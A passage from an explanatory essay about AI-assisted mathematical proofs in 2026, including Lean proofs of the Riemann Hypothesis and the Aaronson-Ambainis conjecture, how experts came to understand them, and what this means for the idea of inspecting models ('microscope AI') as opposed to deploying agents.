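- A zero with real part above 1/2 would contradict that limit, so there are none.
- The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none with real part below 1/2 either.

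Understanding the hard estimate is a much larger task. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a 265-page working guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but doesn't prove any of them outright. The guide dates from two days after the announcement, so it is weak evidence of how far mathematicians will eventually get.

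On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. This is encouraging for inspection because it shows that the first complete description of something may be far longer than necessary. But their "readable" edition has about 300,000 lines, so the shortest version evidently wasn't the easiest to follow. This supports Rowan and Doostan's view that brevity and interpretability are different things.

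Automatic labels have helped only a little. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the original's 175,187 files, uses a classifier to assign each file to an area of mathematics. The classifier agrees with a language model's reading of the file about half the time. Researchers who label features in biology models face a similar problem, without a text in which every step is known to be correct.

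Other results followed within days. On 29 November, Axiom Math (2026) extended the method to a broader family of functions in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields*, taking three deep results from earlier papers as given. The method is therefore reusable, but Axiom Math builds AI systems for mathematics, so the extension may not be evidence that people had understood the original.

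### A proof that experts could follow

People understood another AI proof from the same month much sooner. In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis published a conjecture about polynomials that was meant to settle whether quantum computers can be exponentially faster on random inputs. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof on 6 November 2026. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run. The proof passed verification in Lean, a computer proof checker.

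The conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose values lie between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI gives the example

$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$$

Flipping $x_4$ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of $x_1$ is only 0.02, because flipping it changes the value by 0.2 when $x_2$ is 1 and has no effect otherwise. By the theorem, some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of $v/d$, where $v$ is the variance of the polynomial and $d$ its degree, regardless of the number of bits.

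An ordinary computer can use this to simulate a quantum one. If a quantum computer reads its input $T$ times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most $2T$. The ordinary computer reads the most influential bit, substitutes its value and repeats until the polynomial hardly varies. In the example, learning that $x_4 = 1$ narrows the polynomial's value to between 0.6 and 0.9. For most inputs, the number of bits the ordinary computer has to read grows no faster than a fixed power of $T$, so quantum computers can't have an exponential advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data.

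Two days after the announcement, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that experts had gone through the proof and understood it, though he had not yet done so himself. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan had already written an exposition. They were unusually well prepared because they had proved a special case in August and the new proof built on ideas from mathematicians they knew well.

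Most specialists already believed the theorem, so it changed few minds. They learned more from the proof, which showed how to combine several existing lines of work. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have found a proof within some more years, so the gain over what they would have achieved on their own may be modest.

The two proofs differ in length and in how much mathematics they draw on, and PSI also released an ordinary paper with its code. Experts may also have had more time with PSI's proof, since Aaronson knew about it several weeks before the announcement. Even so, the comparison suggests that how quickly people learn from a capable model depends heavily on what they already know.

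### Asking a model instead of inspecting it

Mathematicians learned both proofs from what the systems wrote, not by looking inside a network. They could also ask for help understanding the text, whereas researchers who find a feature in a biology model have no such help. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the problem and found the paper impossible to read without AI. When she asked the OpenAI model Astra for two key properties of one construction, it worked them out from claims scattered through the paper.

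The November proofs probably weren't stored in the models' weights when training ended either. PSI's system needed days of computation, and Alpöge guided Claude through months of work, according to Torres's summary of a Quanta report. Inspecting the weights beforehand might have revealed useful mathematical concepts, but it is hard to see how it could have revealed the proofs. Inspection can reveal what a model learned in training, but a system can produce further ideas by working on a problem.

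Explanations are less dependable outside mathematics. A language model can give a persuasive but wrong account of why a drug works, and no proof checker will catch the mistake. Experiments can test the account, with the usual time and expense. Inspecting the model can also help if the explanation concerns its own prediction. For example, if a model attributes a diagnosis to fragment length, researchers can alter the internal features that track fragment length and see whether the diagnosis changes.

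Models that people inspect but never deploy probably have their best remaining use in sciences with large datasets and no ready explanations. Pleiades can't describe what it has learned about DNA, so researchers have to look inside it or study its predictions to find out. They could ask a language model to help, as Hubinger suggests, but its interpretations may just repeat published knowledge. If the language model also plans and runs experiments, it is the kind of agent that microscope AI was meant to avoid.

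Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with agents, but Hubinger's post suggests that developers might rely on microscopes for some time if interpretability tools became very good and the leading group was far ahead of its rivals. The November proofs mean that developers would give up more by making that choice, since a group that only inspected its best model would probably have missed both proofs.
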